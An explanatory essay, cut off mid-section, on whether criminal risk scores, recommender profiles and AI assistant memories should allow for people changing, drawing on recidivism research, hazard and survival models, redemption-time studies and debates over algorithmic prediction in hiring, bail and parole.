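# Should AI systems that model people assume those people can change?

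## How scores, profiles and assistant memories carry the past forward

Many AI systems use records of what a person has done. A risk score uses old arrests and convictions, a video recommender uses old clicks, and an AI assistant with memory uses notes from earlier conversations. Someone has to decide how much these systems should allow for the possibility that the person has changed since, or still could. Criminologists, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have all worked on versions of this question.

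In a hypothetical case, police arrested a man for burglary when he was 18, and prosecutors dropped the charge. He is now 30, has had no arrests since, and is applying for a job as a warehouse supervisor. The employer runs a background check that produces a score. YouTube picks videos for him, and he drafts his application with an AI assistant that has kept notes on him for two years.

### The employer's score

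The check starts from court and police records, which label the same offence in different ways. One court writes "burglary", another "Forced Ent" and a third "Burg", according to an article on background-check software from SHRM, a trade body for human-resources staff. The company Checkr uses machine learning to put the labels of some 6,000 jurisdictions into one vocabulary. An employer can then set a rule, such as hiring nobody with a felony burglary conviction, and the software finds the burglary charges and applies the rule. The example doesn't distinguish charges from convictions, which would matter for this man because he has a charge but no conviction. Whether an employer may use the arrest at all depends on where he lives. Thirty-seven states and more than 150 cities and counties have fair-chance hiring laws, according to *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination* (2026), and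 some of those laws forbid the use of arrest records.

Unlike a rule, which gives a yes or no, a risk score gives a number. Criminologists have produced such scores since the 1920s, according to *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015). In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, the philosopher Jorgensen (2021) describes a 1933 tool that helped parole boards in Chicago. It sorted inmates into nine rough groups by marital status, work history, prior arrests and conduct in prison, and gave the board the rearrest rate among earlier members of the inmate's group. Later tools weight each variable instead of sorting people into nine groups, but they still estimate a person's risk from the records of similar people. Suppose a database holds 1,000 people who match a man on every variable the tool uses, and police rearrested 300 of them within three years. The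 tool would give him a score of 30%. Jorgensen stresses that this figure is based on other people's behaviour and reflects no deep insight into him.

In *Safe to Hire*, Chase, Bushway and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind for job candidates, using records from seven US states that span 1992 to 2021. It is a Cox proportional hazards model, which starts from a baseline hazard (the chance that the event happens in a given period if it hasn't happened already) and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the candidate's record.

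How well a risk score reflects change depends largely on which facts it uses. Static factors, such as age at first arrest or a prior conviction, cannot be undone by later conduct. Dynamic factors, such as employment or current drug use, can get better or worse, and the Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that they may change on their own or through intervention. A tool that uses only static factors will give a person the same score at 30 as at 18 if nothing has been added to their record, whatever else they have done since. Public Safety Canada's *Approaches to offender risk assessment* (1999) describes such assessments as "unable to measure changes in risk levels".

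Some factors are hard to classify as static or dynamic. Current age changes, but it only increases, and no programme can alter it. Time clean, meaning the time a person has spent in the community since their last arrest or conviction, grows without any effort by an employer or probation officer, and a new arrest resets it to zero. Jorgensen counts years since the last offence as dynamic. A tool can also treat a past event differently as it ages, even though the event itself can't be undone. The Public Safety Assessment, which US judges consult when they decide on release before trial, has nine factors, and the list from Advancing Pretrial separates a missed court date in the past two years from an older one.

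A risk score is calibrated if, among people given a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. A calibrated score can still be useless for telling one candidate from another, because a model that gave everybody with a record the group's average rate would be calibrated. A calibration check also applies only to the population on which it was done. Suppose a tool is calibrated for 18-year-olds in the month after an arrest, and it gives the man 30%. With the same static inputs, it will give him 30% again twelve years later. By then, the people comparable to him are those who have also gone twelve years without an arrest, and a check on 18-year-olds cannot establish the rate for that group.

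That mismatch is common in hiring because risk tools were built for the different decisions that criminal-justice agencies make. *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) points out that current methods estimate risk at the last conviction or at release from prison, while the background check often comes many years later. It proposes a reset principle, which requires the estimate to be as of the day of the check. The full report, *Providing Another Chance* (2022), adds that most background checks take too little account of time without a new conviction. Bushway and colleagues also advise building such models from convictions and leaving out arrests, in which case this man would have no history for the model to use. For federal prisoners, the US Code (2019) provides for periodic reassessment on indicators of progress and regression "that can reasonably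 be expected to change while in prison". A man who left the justice system at 18 has no scheduled reassessment, so his score changes only if somebody runs a new check and one of the model's inputs has changed.

### The recommender's profile

A profile is the stored description of a person that a system uses to decide how to treat them. YouTube says the main signals in its profiles are the videos a viewer has watched, searches, channel subscriptions, likes and dislikes, clicks on "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel", and answers to satisfaction surveys. The burglary arrest is not on that list, but a search for how to seal an arrest record would be recorded.

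From these signals the system infers which topics and formats the man seems to favour. It also compares his habits with those of similar viewers and looks for videos they enjoyed. It then ranks the candidates using factors that, according to YouTube, include the device and the time of day. His watch history matters more on the homepage, which relies mainly on it, than in the choice of what to play next, which relies mainly on the video now playing. So if he watched street-racing clips for years and has recently started watching videos about stock control, the homepage can draw on a long record of racing, while the suggestions beside a stock-control video are based mainly on that video.

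Every video the man finishes, skips or dismisses can alter his profile. YouTube tells video makers that its system adapts as their audience's interests evolve, but it doesn't say how quickly a clip from years ago loses its influence. What he watches tonight also depends partly on what the homepage offered him, so the system revises his profile using evidence that the profile helped produce. This is a case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the outcomes or data it is meant to predict. The same effect is harder to see in the employer's score.

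He can also delete his watch history or turn it off. If he has no significant earlier history, the homepage then shows just a search bar and a menu. No employer's system gives him a comparable option for the arrest. Checkr lets candidates attach their own account of a charge through a feature called Candidate Stories, according to its *Make hiring decisions that are fast, compliant, and safe*, but this doesn't remove the charge.

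### The assistant's memory

A language model, the kind of AI behind chat assistants, does not by default carry anything from one conversation into the next. It works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Developers add memory by keeping information in files outside the model (Ireri, 2025, *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*). Software saves notes about the user and later adds the relevant ones to the context window along with a new request. If the man mentioned last winter that he wanted night shifts, that note may still be in the file, and the assistant may offer his availability at night in a letter it drafts for him today.

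The notes differ in how they are made and whether they are updated. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, wrote notes during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's 2026 product announcement, *Dreaming*, those notes tended to become outdated. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that builds a picture of the user from past chats, and the 2026 version also rewrites entries as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went there in July 2026.

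The Singapore example is easy because the system can resolve it by checking the date. But it can't tell from the date that a man has stopped wanting night shifts, or has made up with a brother he complained about. For those changes, it needs new evidence from the conversations or a correction from the user.

The man's control over what an assistant remembers about him varies by company. Claude will not save his arrest to memory, even if he asks, because Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists criminal history among the subjects that are never saved. However, the chat in which he mentions the arrest stays in his history, and a paying user can have Claude search for it. Gemini, with its memory feature on, may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its responses, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Google deletes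 saved activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period.

Removing information from an assistant's memory can be harder than it looks. To stop Gemini from personalising on the basis of a chat, Google tells users to delete the chat. In Claude, memory entries drawn from a chat survive its deletion, and the user has to remove them separately. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button reduces later references to the information but leaves the source in place, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

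Calibration has no obvious counterpart here. The employer's score is a percentage that somebody can compare with what happened, but the line about night shifts is a present-tense statement with no probability attached, and it is either still true or not.

### Four meanings of "assuming people can change"

For these systems, the demand that AI should assume people can change includes at least four demands. A designer could meet any one of them and neglect the rest.

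Assuming that people can change may mean that the model represents change over time. Its inputs can change, its facts are dated, and its estimate refers to today. This makes the estimate more accurate but not necessarily more lenient. If someone lost their job last month, a risk score that includes employment may well go up.

It may also mean that the model accounts for its own effect on the person. The man can lose the warehouse job because of a high score, and unemployment is one of the dynamic factors that go into such scores. A homepage full of racing clips makes him more likely to watch one. Hourly updates would not fix this, because a model can track a person's behaviour closely and still treat it as what he would have done anyway.

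On another reading, we should treat people as able to change whatever the odds, even if the score is accurate. Jorgensen quotes the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that respect for a defendant means judging him "as an autonomous agent, who determines his own actions". Duff grants in the same passage that an observer might think it very likely that the man has chosen crime. His point is about what others may do to someone because of such a belief before the person's own criminal conduct has confirmed it. The demand therefore applies at least as much to the employer who reads the score as to the people who built it. For the assistant, it might mean helping the man who dropped two evening courses plan another without bringing them up.

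Finally, it may mean that the person controls which past is used. The man has a lot of control over his watch history and his assistant's notes, but very little over court records, because legislatures mostly decide how those are used. His control can reduce accuracy, since he may delete something true and recent. It also doesn't always favour change, because he may prefer to keep an old description of himself that no longer fits.

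People who disagree about how such systems should work tend to have different demands in mind. Five views recur:

- Those who hold that past behaviour should decide the prediction want whatever record forecasts best, so of the four demands they stress the representation of change over time, and only as far as it improves the forecast.
- Those who want change measured and kept up to date stress that same demand but make it a requirement, because they regard an estimate from years ago as an answer to the wrong question.
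- Those who believe people are owed belief in their capacity to change stress treating the person as able to change whatever the odds.
- Those who would judge a prediction by what it brings about stress the model's effect on the person.
- Those who want the record of the past to expire stress control over which past is used, whether the person exercises it or a law does so on their behalf, even where the old facts would still help a forecast.

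## The view that past behaviour should decide the prediction

People who want the record to decide a prediction can accept that people change. They argue that the score already accounts for this. The 30% score in the earlier example was based on 1,000 people, and the 700 whom police did not rearrest include everyone who gave up crime. Lowering one person's score because he may have changed counts that possibility twice, unless some fact about him sets him apart from the rest.

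On this view, a person's record should decide the prediction because little else predicts as well. *Statement of Shawn D. Bushway* lists the four best predictors of risk among people who have offended as age, criminal history, race and sex, and notes that most tools use only criminal history. The type of offence matters much less than employers might expect, because people who offend seldom specialise.

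The cost of unsupported optimism is easy to calculate. A common measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a fraction q of a group has the outcome, and a forecaster gives everybody in it the probability p, the average error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

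If 30% of a group will repeat a past behaviour, a forecast of 30% for each member has an average squared error of 0.21. The forecaster can't get below that without more information about the individuals. A forecast of 20% has an average squared error of 0.22. A forecaster who assumes change without evidence therefore does worse over many cases, though only slightly in this example.

That error may harm other people. Pennsylvania's parole forecasts, described below, grew out of a review that the governor ordered in 2008 after parolees shot and killed two police officers. On this view, people whom a release may harm have a claim to the most accurate forecast available, and so does a prisoner whom the parole board would otherwise keep locked up by mistake.

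### Statistical rules and expert judgment

An early test of records against experts used parole cases from Illinois in the 1920s. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age and whether he had held a job, scored each as 0 or 1, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

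Burgess then compared his method with two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men who had come before the parole board. When the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for his method. When they predicted a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for his method. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess's method gave a prediction for everyone.

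The psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons of clinicians' predictions with those of statistical rules in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He concluded that the rules were seldom worse and often much better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. By Recht's count of its 136 comparisons, the mechanical method was clearly ahead in 46%, the two were close in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly ahead in under 6%.

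Meehl knew that a clinician can notice things a formula leaves out. In his example, a table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Someone who says a person has changed is often claiming to have noticed something that similarly makes the usual rate inapplicable. Meehl still wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word." He proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they make such exceptions, and ignoring them if they do worse than the table.

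Recht accepts the results but thinks the contest was rigged in the formula's favour. Meehl required a short list of possible outcomes, gave the clinician and the formula the same data, and judged both by their average success. Under those rules, as the Brier calculation shows, the best possible forecast for anyone is the rate among people with the same data, and statistical methods estimate rates. This argument doesn't determine which data to use. If an employer adds the years since a man's last arrest to the formula, the best forecast becomes the rate among people with the same record and number of clean years. Meehl's result is therefore a reason to use a formula instead of a hunch, but it gives no reason to prefer old facts to new ones.

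This view also assumes that the future resembles the past. Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because the old rates become outdated, while medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

### Forecasts in bail and parole decisions

Judges who set bail have to predict what a defendant will do before trial, so better forecasts could improve their decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges in New York City with an algorithm trained on past cases. The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

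They got around this partly by using the differences between judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. A researcher can take the 90, remove the ten that the algorithm ranks as riskiest, as if they had been jailed, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. Court records show how the defendants in both groups behaved, because judges had released them all.

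In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law. These estimates assume that judges would follow the algorithm's ranking, which they may not do.

Some evidence comes from Pennsylvania, where the parole board had machine-learning forecasts when it made real decisions. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) describes a model that sorted prisoners into three groups by predicted outcome: arrest for a violent crime, arrest for another crime, or no arrest. Its inputs included old facts, such as age at first arrest, and newer ones, such as misconduct in prison. Of the people paroled after their first mandatory hearing, 58% had a new arrest within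 two years. Berk projected that the figure would have been about 27% if the board had released only people in the no-arrest group. That is a large improvement, but it means the most favourable forecast was wrong for more than one person in four.

The board treated the forecasts as additional information and was free to disregard them. To see whether they changed its decisions, Berk looked at cases from the second half of 2012, when some forecasts arrived too late for the hearing. The board paroled 62% of first-time candidates without a forecast and 58% of those with one. The pattern of releases across the three groups was also much the same with or without a forecast, probably because the board already had most of the information that went into the model.

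Rearrests nevertheless fell. Berk compared 10,381 people released before and after the forecasts became generally available, allowing for a steady trend over time. Relative to no arrest, the odds of a nonviolent arrest under supervision fell by 19%, and those of a violent arrest by 34%. Applied to the odds he reports for the period just before the change, these reductions would lower the share of parolees with any arrest under supervision from roughly 35% to 30%.

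A drop of that size is hard to explain when there was so little change in whom the board released. Berk suggests that training in the use of the forecasts may have led members to look more closely at nonviolent prisoners, and he acknowledges that other changes in parole practice at the time could have inflated the estimate. The study is decent evidence that forecasts didn't harm public safety and may have improved it, but it can't show what would happen if decisions were based on the record alone.

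More accurate forecasts don't necessarily lead to harsher decisions. Berk thought the clearest benefit might be in identifying nonviolent prisoners who were likely to achieve desistance, the process of stopping offending and not starting again. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* used predicted arrests to evaluate New York's parole board and found that it was refusing to release low-risk prisoners.

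### The claim that differences between people last

One theory in criminology would explain why an old criminal record stays informative. In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued that people differ in self-control, that upbringing largely settles these differences in childhood, and that the differences last for life. On their account, everybody offends less with age, but those who offended more than their peers at 18 will still tend to do so at 40. They doubted that a job or a marriage does much to reform anyone, arguing instead that people with more self-control are more likely to keep a job or stay married.

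In a simple version of the claim, each person's hazard of offending is a hazard that depends on age, multiplied by a fixed number for that person, as in the Cox model for job candidates. Suppose two men have yearly hazards of 40% and 10% at age 20, and both fall by four fifths, to 8% and 2%, by age 40. The first man is still four times as likely to offend as the second, but he is less likely to offend than the second man was at 20. So even if Gottfredson and Hirschi are right, a tool that gives a man the same score at 30 as at 18 is wrong.

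Risk also falls the longer people go without an arrest, but this can happen even if the differences between them are fixed. Suppose 50 men each have a 40% chance of arrest every year, another 50 have a 10% chance, and ageing has no effect. After five years, about four of the first group and 30 of the second will have avoided arrest. The average yearly chance of arrest among those still clean will have dropped from 25% to about 13%, although no man's own chance has changed, because most of the men left were low-risk from the start. Bushway gives the same caution in his statement, writing that time since the last conviction may be a good signal and not a cause.

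An employer who only wants a forecast can use the 13% figure without knowing which explanation is right. The explanation matters more to a probation service deciding whether to pay for job training, since Gottfredson and Hirschi would expect training to do little for adults.

### How well anyone can predict a life

In the Brier example, the unavoidable error was 0.21, and lowering the score by ten points added only 0.01 to the error. Research on predicting people's lives suggests that a large unavoidable error is normal.

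The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which hundreds of researchers used survey data on American children from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The organisers judged entries by R², the share of squared error a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone, so a perfect model scores 1. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only modestly better than a regression with four variables.

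Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, in case the earlier six were unusually hard to predict. They used more than 15,000 input variables and up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were still hard to predict, and even for the most predictable ones, this elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple one. The sample for this stage was 2,121 families, which is small for so many variables, so a larger dataset might allow better predictions.

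*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. The researchers trained it on Danish registry data covering six million people and used it to predict, among other things, who would die within four years. Their results showed that the order and timing of events carry information that a flat list of facts leaves out. However, death within four years depends heavily on age and health, so predicting it well is little evidence that a model can predict whether someone will reoffend or keep a job.

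In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) made more progress with less data by starting from a language model that already had general knowledge about jobs, schooling and illness. They trained it on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans to predict the next event in a person's life and the age at which it would happen. It predicted both correctly 35.3% of the time, against 15.0% for the next-best method. Most of that gain is in timing, since it predicted the type of event correctly 61.6% of the time, against 58.2%. Some sequences are also nearly automatic, such as the end of military service following its start. All the models did worse between the ages of 20 and 30, when many events happen close together. Most of the years since the warehouse applicant's arrest fall in that decade.

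If a model can't tell the members of a group apart, the group's rate is still the best forecast for each of them, so these results don't make optimism more accurate. But the results do weaken the case for letting that forecast settle a decision, because any cut-off will flag many people who would have done nothing wrong. Bushway, who thinks statistical rules usually beat individual judgment, calls the overall quality of prediction in this field "modest at best".

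### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that institutions should not decide this way unless they can justify it. By "predictive optimization" they mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person on the strength of the prediction. They examined eight such systems, including tools for bail, hiring and child protection, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in every one:

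- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The measured outcome differs from the one that matters.
- The training data don't match the people the tool is used on.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Accuracy differs between groups in ways that technical fixes can't remove.
- People have no adequate way to contest a decision.
- People change their behaviour to suit the measure.

A criminal record counts arrests and convictions, so a tool trained on it predicts both what the person will do and what police and courts will do. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents collect more arrests for the same conduct, and an accurate forecast of arrest will overstate their offending. There is also a limit to how well reoffending can be predicted. Wang and colleagues cite a test of COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, in which people with little or no expertise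 in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as well as the tool did. A formula using only age and number of past convictions also came close to matching COMPAS, which had 137 inputs. This supports the claim that the record holds most of the usable information, but it also shows that a complicated tool adds little to it.

Defenders reply that the usual alternative to a flawed forecast is a human guess, which is also flawed. Mullainathan, one of the researchers on the New York bail study, writes with a co-author that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge's decisions vary from day to day. Judges also release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. Abolishing the algorithm would leave those decisions in place, and they are often harder to inspect than a formula. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument, granting that a flawed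 system may be legitimate if every available alternative would do other serious harm.

But they dispute that a human guess is the only alternative. An institution can write a simple public rule, or set a minimum standard and choose by lottery among those who meet it. Meehl's evidence doesn't count against either option, since both replace the expert's discretion with a fixed procedure. The warehouse employer could exclude applicants with a recent conviction for theft, check that the rest can do the work, and draw lots if too many qualify. The past would still play a role, but nobody would have to estimate how likely this man is to offend.

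## The view that change should be measured and kept up to date

An employer who excludes applicants with a recent theft conviction has to decide what counts as recent. American rules often use seven years. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, applies that period to certain convictions when it clears workers for the secure areas of ports. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) knew of no data behind the choice and suspected that seven years was chosen because five seemed too short and ten too long.

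People who hold this view would use data to estimate how much people change. They agree that a record predicts behaviour, but they count years without an offence as part of the record and want a tool to include those years up to the day someone uses it.

### The hazard of a new arrest

Their basic measure is the hazard of a new arrest in a given year, calculated only among people who have stayed clean until then:

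h(t) = people with a new arrest in year t ÷ people with no new arrest before year t

Suppose police arrest 1,000 people for the first time and arrest 200 of them again within a year. The hazard in year one is 20%. If police then arrest 120 of the remaining 800 in year two, the hazard that year is 15%. The 15% figure applies to a job applicant who has gone a year without another arrest. The two-year total of 32% applies only to someone who has just been arrested.

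Blumstein and Nakamura estimated hazards from New York State's records of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in 1980. They concentrated on people who were 16, 18 or 20 at the time, and they counted any later arrest except for drunk driving. They then looked for the point, which they called T*, at which the hazard falls to the arrest rate of all New Yorkers of the same age. These are the clean years it took:

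| First arrest for | At age 16 | At age 18 | At age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

By this measure, the warehouse applicant, whom police arrested for burglary at 18, reached T* at about 22. He is now 30.

Someone with an arrest can have a lower risk than the general population because the general population includes people arrested last month. The New York rate also counts arrests rather than people, so a man arrested three times in one year counts three times. Both features make T* easier to reach. At the crossing point, the hazard is still about 10% a year.

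An employer with several applicants might want a stricter comparison, with people who have never had an arrest. Blumstein and Nakamura estimated that this group's hazard is under 3% even at 16, when it is highest. The hazard of people with one old arrest came close to that level but stayed above it even after 20 years, so they had to define "close enough". Their answer, T**, is the first year in which

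upper end of the 95% confidence interval for h(t) ≤ hazard of the never-arrested + δ

where δ is the extra risk that the employer will tolerate. If δ is five percentage points, T** for someone first arrested at 18 is 4.8 years for a property crime and 8.0 years for a violent one. The upper end of the interval protects against a statistical trap. If researchers only asked whether they could detect a difference between the groups, a smaller study would give a shorter wait, because it would be worse at detecting one.

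Five points is a generous tolerance, though. Since the never-arrested hazard is below 3%, an applicant can pass with more than two and a half times that risk. Blumstein and Nakamura note that T** could be as long as 25 years if the tolerance is low enough. T** depends on how much risk the employer accepts as well as on how fast risk falls, which can be measured from the data.

The estimates have other limits. New York's files don't show arrests in other states, so some people who appear to have no new arrests do have them, and the true waiting times are probably longer. The files also leave out people whose only arrests were sealed. Those people may well be lower-risk, in which case leaving them out would make the estimated times too long. Blumstein and Nakamura also expected people with convictions to need longer than people whose cases ended in dismissal or acquittal, and the warehouse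 applicant's charge never led to a conviction.

New York in 1980 might also have been unusual. To check, Blumstein and Nakamura (2012), in *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times*, repeated the analysis with people first arrested in 1985 and 1990 and with data from Florida and Illinois, and found reasonably similar times. They also found that the gap in rearrest risk between black and white people narrows as clean time grows. People whose first arrest was for violence were more likely to have a second arrest for violence, which qualifies the claim that the type of offence hardly matters, although this link weakened with time.

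### How long the return to ordinary risk takes

Research on this question grew partly out of a court case. In *The Accidental Expert*, Bushway recalls that an appeals court asked whether people with a record ever reach the same risk as people without one, and if so when. He and the criminologists Megan Kurlychek and Robert Brame answered by studying birth cohorts, which consist of everyone born in a place at a certain time and so include people with no record. Their papers later became the main basis for the 2012 guidance on criminal records from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces US laws against job discrimination.

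In Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway's Philadelphia cohort, the risks of people with old records and people with none became similar after six or seven years but did not match, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile *Megan Kurlychek*. *Enduring Risk?* (2007), their study of people born in 1942 who grew up in Racine, Wisconsin, found "little to no distinguishable difference" in risk between those whose last police contact was many years old and those who had never had one. However, birth cohorts contain few people with both a record and a long clean period, so the Racine result may partly reflect the small-sample problem that Blumstein and Nakamura wanted to avoid.

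These studies mostly concern people who offended young and not very often. *Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks* (Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland, 2011) included people with longer records, using a Dutch group of convicted people whom researchers had followed for decades. Young people with a first conviction came to resemble people without convictions after about ten clean years, and older people did so considerably sooner. People with extensive records took more than 20 years or never did.

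The psychologist R. Karl Hanson reviewed this work in *Long-Term Recidivism Studies Show That Desistance Is the Norm* (2018). He concluded that most people with a record present about the same risk as the general population after roughly ten years without an offence, or five if they offended as juveniles. The pattern was similar for sexual and other offences. His conclusion is about most people, so the Dutch exceptions don't contradict it, but a ten-year rule would be too short for some of the people with the longest records.

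The answers therefore range from under four years to more than twenty. They vary with the people studied, whether researchers count arrests or convictions, and the comparison group. DeWitt and colleagues point out in *Redeemed Compared to Whom?* that comparing people with others their own age produces a different cut-off for each age, whereas employers need to decide how much risk is reasonable to accept. RAND, where Bushway worked on background checks, notes in its 2024 brief for employers, *Resetting the Record*, that an older candidate with a conviction may be less likely to get a new one than a younger candidate with none. An employer who turns down a 45-year-old over an old conviction and hires a 19-year-old with a clean record may therefore be taking the greater risk.

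### Estimating risk on the day of the check

A cut-off treats someone one day short of it like someone convicted last week. The reset principle avoids this by giving each person an estimate that falls gradually as their clean time grows. To make such estimates, Bushway and colleagues used a survival function, a tool that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients will live. Here S(t) is the chance of going t years without a new conviction, and it comes from multiplying together the chances of getting through each year:

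S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

For someone who has been clean for s years, the chance of staying clean for another t years is S(s + t) ÷ S(s).

Suppose a group's yearly hazards of reoffending are 22.5%, 18.5%, 15.0%, 12.0% and 9.8% in the first five years, then fall from 8.2% in year six to 5.6% in year ten. At the start, a member has a 43% chance of staying clean for five years. A member who has already been clean for five years has a 71% chance of staying clean for five more. A tool that always dates its estimate from the last conviction would give both people a five-year risk of 57%, about twice the second person's correct risk of 29%.

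Bushway and colleagues built their model from North Carolina conviction records covering more than a million people. Most people with a conviction never got another. About 75% of people with a first conviction had no second one within ten years, according to RAND. After enough time without a new conviction, even people with the most extensive records had risks similar to those of people who started in the lowest-risk group.

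This result and the Dutch one can both be true because they use different comparison groups. The North Carolina researchers compared people with long records to other people with convictions, while the Dutch study compared them to people with no convictions, whose risk is lower. The risk for people with long records could fall to the level of the first group and still be higher than that of the second.

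The model's estimates matched actual reconviction rates well, but Bushway and colleagues call it a starting point for research and want more work on bias before anyone builds a hiring tool on it. Conviction records reflect racial bias in the justice system, and a model trained on them will too. Bushway also warns that for people who have been in prison, time since release may matter more than time since conviction. A man who spent eight of the past ten years in prison doesn't have ten clean years. Bushway adds that researchers measure these risks where people already lose jobs because of their records (a later section asks whether records themselves cause reoffending).

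### Why figures for released prisoners look worse

The best-known American figures look much bleaker. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the federal agency that collects crime data, followed people who left state prisons in 24 states in 2008. Police arrested 82% of them again within ten years.

Some of the difference from North Carolina's 25% comes from what each study counted. Arrests are more common than convictions, and people who leave prison have usually committed more crimes, or more serious ones, than people with a first conviction, many of whom never go to prison. The 82% also counts everyone arrested since the day of release, including in the first few months, so it doesn't describe the risk of someone who has been out for nine years without an arrest.

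The agency's sample also overrepresents people who go in and out of prison often, because it includes everyone released in a given year and they are more likely to be released in any given year. Suppose that over 20 years, 70 people go to prison once and 30 people go five times each. The repeat prisoners are 30% of the people but account for 150 of the 220 releases, or 68%. A study that follows releases will find that 55% of them end in a return to prison, although 70% of the people never went back.

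William Rhodes and colleagues made this argument in *Following Incarceration, Most Released Offenders Never Return to Prison* (2016). After correcting for the over-representation of repeat prisoners, they estimated that two out of three people who leave prison never return. Return to prison is a narrower outcome than arrest, so their figure doesn't show that the agency's 82% is wrong. The 82% accurately describes a year's releases, and a prison service needs it to plan for the next year. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *A radical new approach to measuring recidivism risk* argues that employers who rely on such figures overestimate the risk from someone who has lived in the community for years without trouble.

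In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Logan, Wright and Meyers (2025) argue that high reoffending rates are the historical norm and that a century of rehabilitation efforts has failed to lower the overall rate. If they are right, governments should expect less from rehabilitation programmes. But the rate can stay the same for each new group of released prisoners even if the risk falls among the members of every group as they get older. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that the state knows how to make people stop offending than to the claim that many people do stop.

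### What a falling hazard can hide

In the earlier example of 100 men, the group's hazard fell through sorting alone, because arrests removed mostly the high-risk men. The same could be true of the group in the reset example, whose yearly hazard fell from 22.5% to 8.2% after five clean years. Suppose half of its members have a hazard of 40% every year and the other half have a hazard of 5%. After t clean years, the shares of the two halves still in the group are 0.6 and 0.95, each multiplied by itself t times, so the group's hazard in the following year is

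(0.4 × 0.6ᵗ + 0.05 × 0.95ᵗ) ÷ (0.6ᵗ + 0.95ᵗ)

With t at zero this is 22.5%, and with t at five it is 8.2%.

The same arithmetic can produce a pattern like the Dutch one. If 90% of a group has the 40% hazard, as might be true of people with long records, the group's hazard is still about 22% after five clean years and takes ten to fall to 8%. So the slower convergence of people with long records doesn't show that they change more slowly, because sorting alone would also slow the convergence.

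A second group could have the same yearly figures if everyone in it started with a hazard of 22.5% and improved at the same pace, reaching 8.2% in year six. No one could tell the two groups apart from records that show only when each person was next arrested. A longer clean period in the second group means that a man is behaving differently, while in the first group, where each man's hazard is fixed, it means only that an observer has learned which kind of man he was all along.

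Because of this difference, a company that sells a score as a measure of rehabilitation is claiming more than falling hazards can support. But sorting alone can't explain the decline, since offending falls with age across the whole population, and people cannot all have been low-risk from the start.

### Evidence that people change

Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing the same person at different times. The sociologists Robert Sampson and John Laub traced the lives of 500 boys who had been in Massachusetts reform schools around 1940, following some of them to age 70. In a 2006 analysis with Christopher Wimer, they found that the same man's odds of offending were about 35% lower when he was married than when he wasn't. Sampson and Laub had earlier linked steady work to giving up crime too. They argue that a job or a marriage gives a man something to lose, fills his time, separates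 him from old friends and puts him around people who notice what he does.

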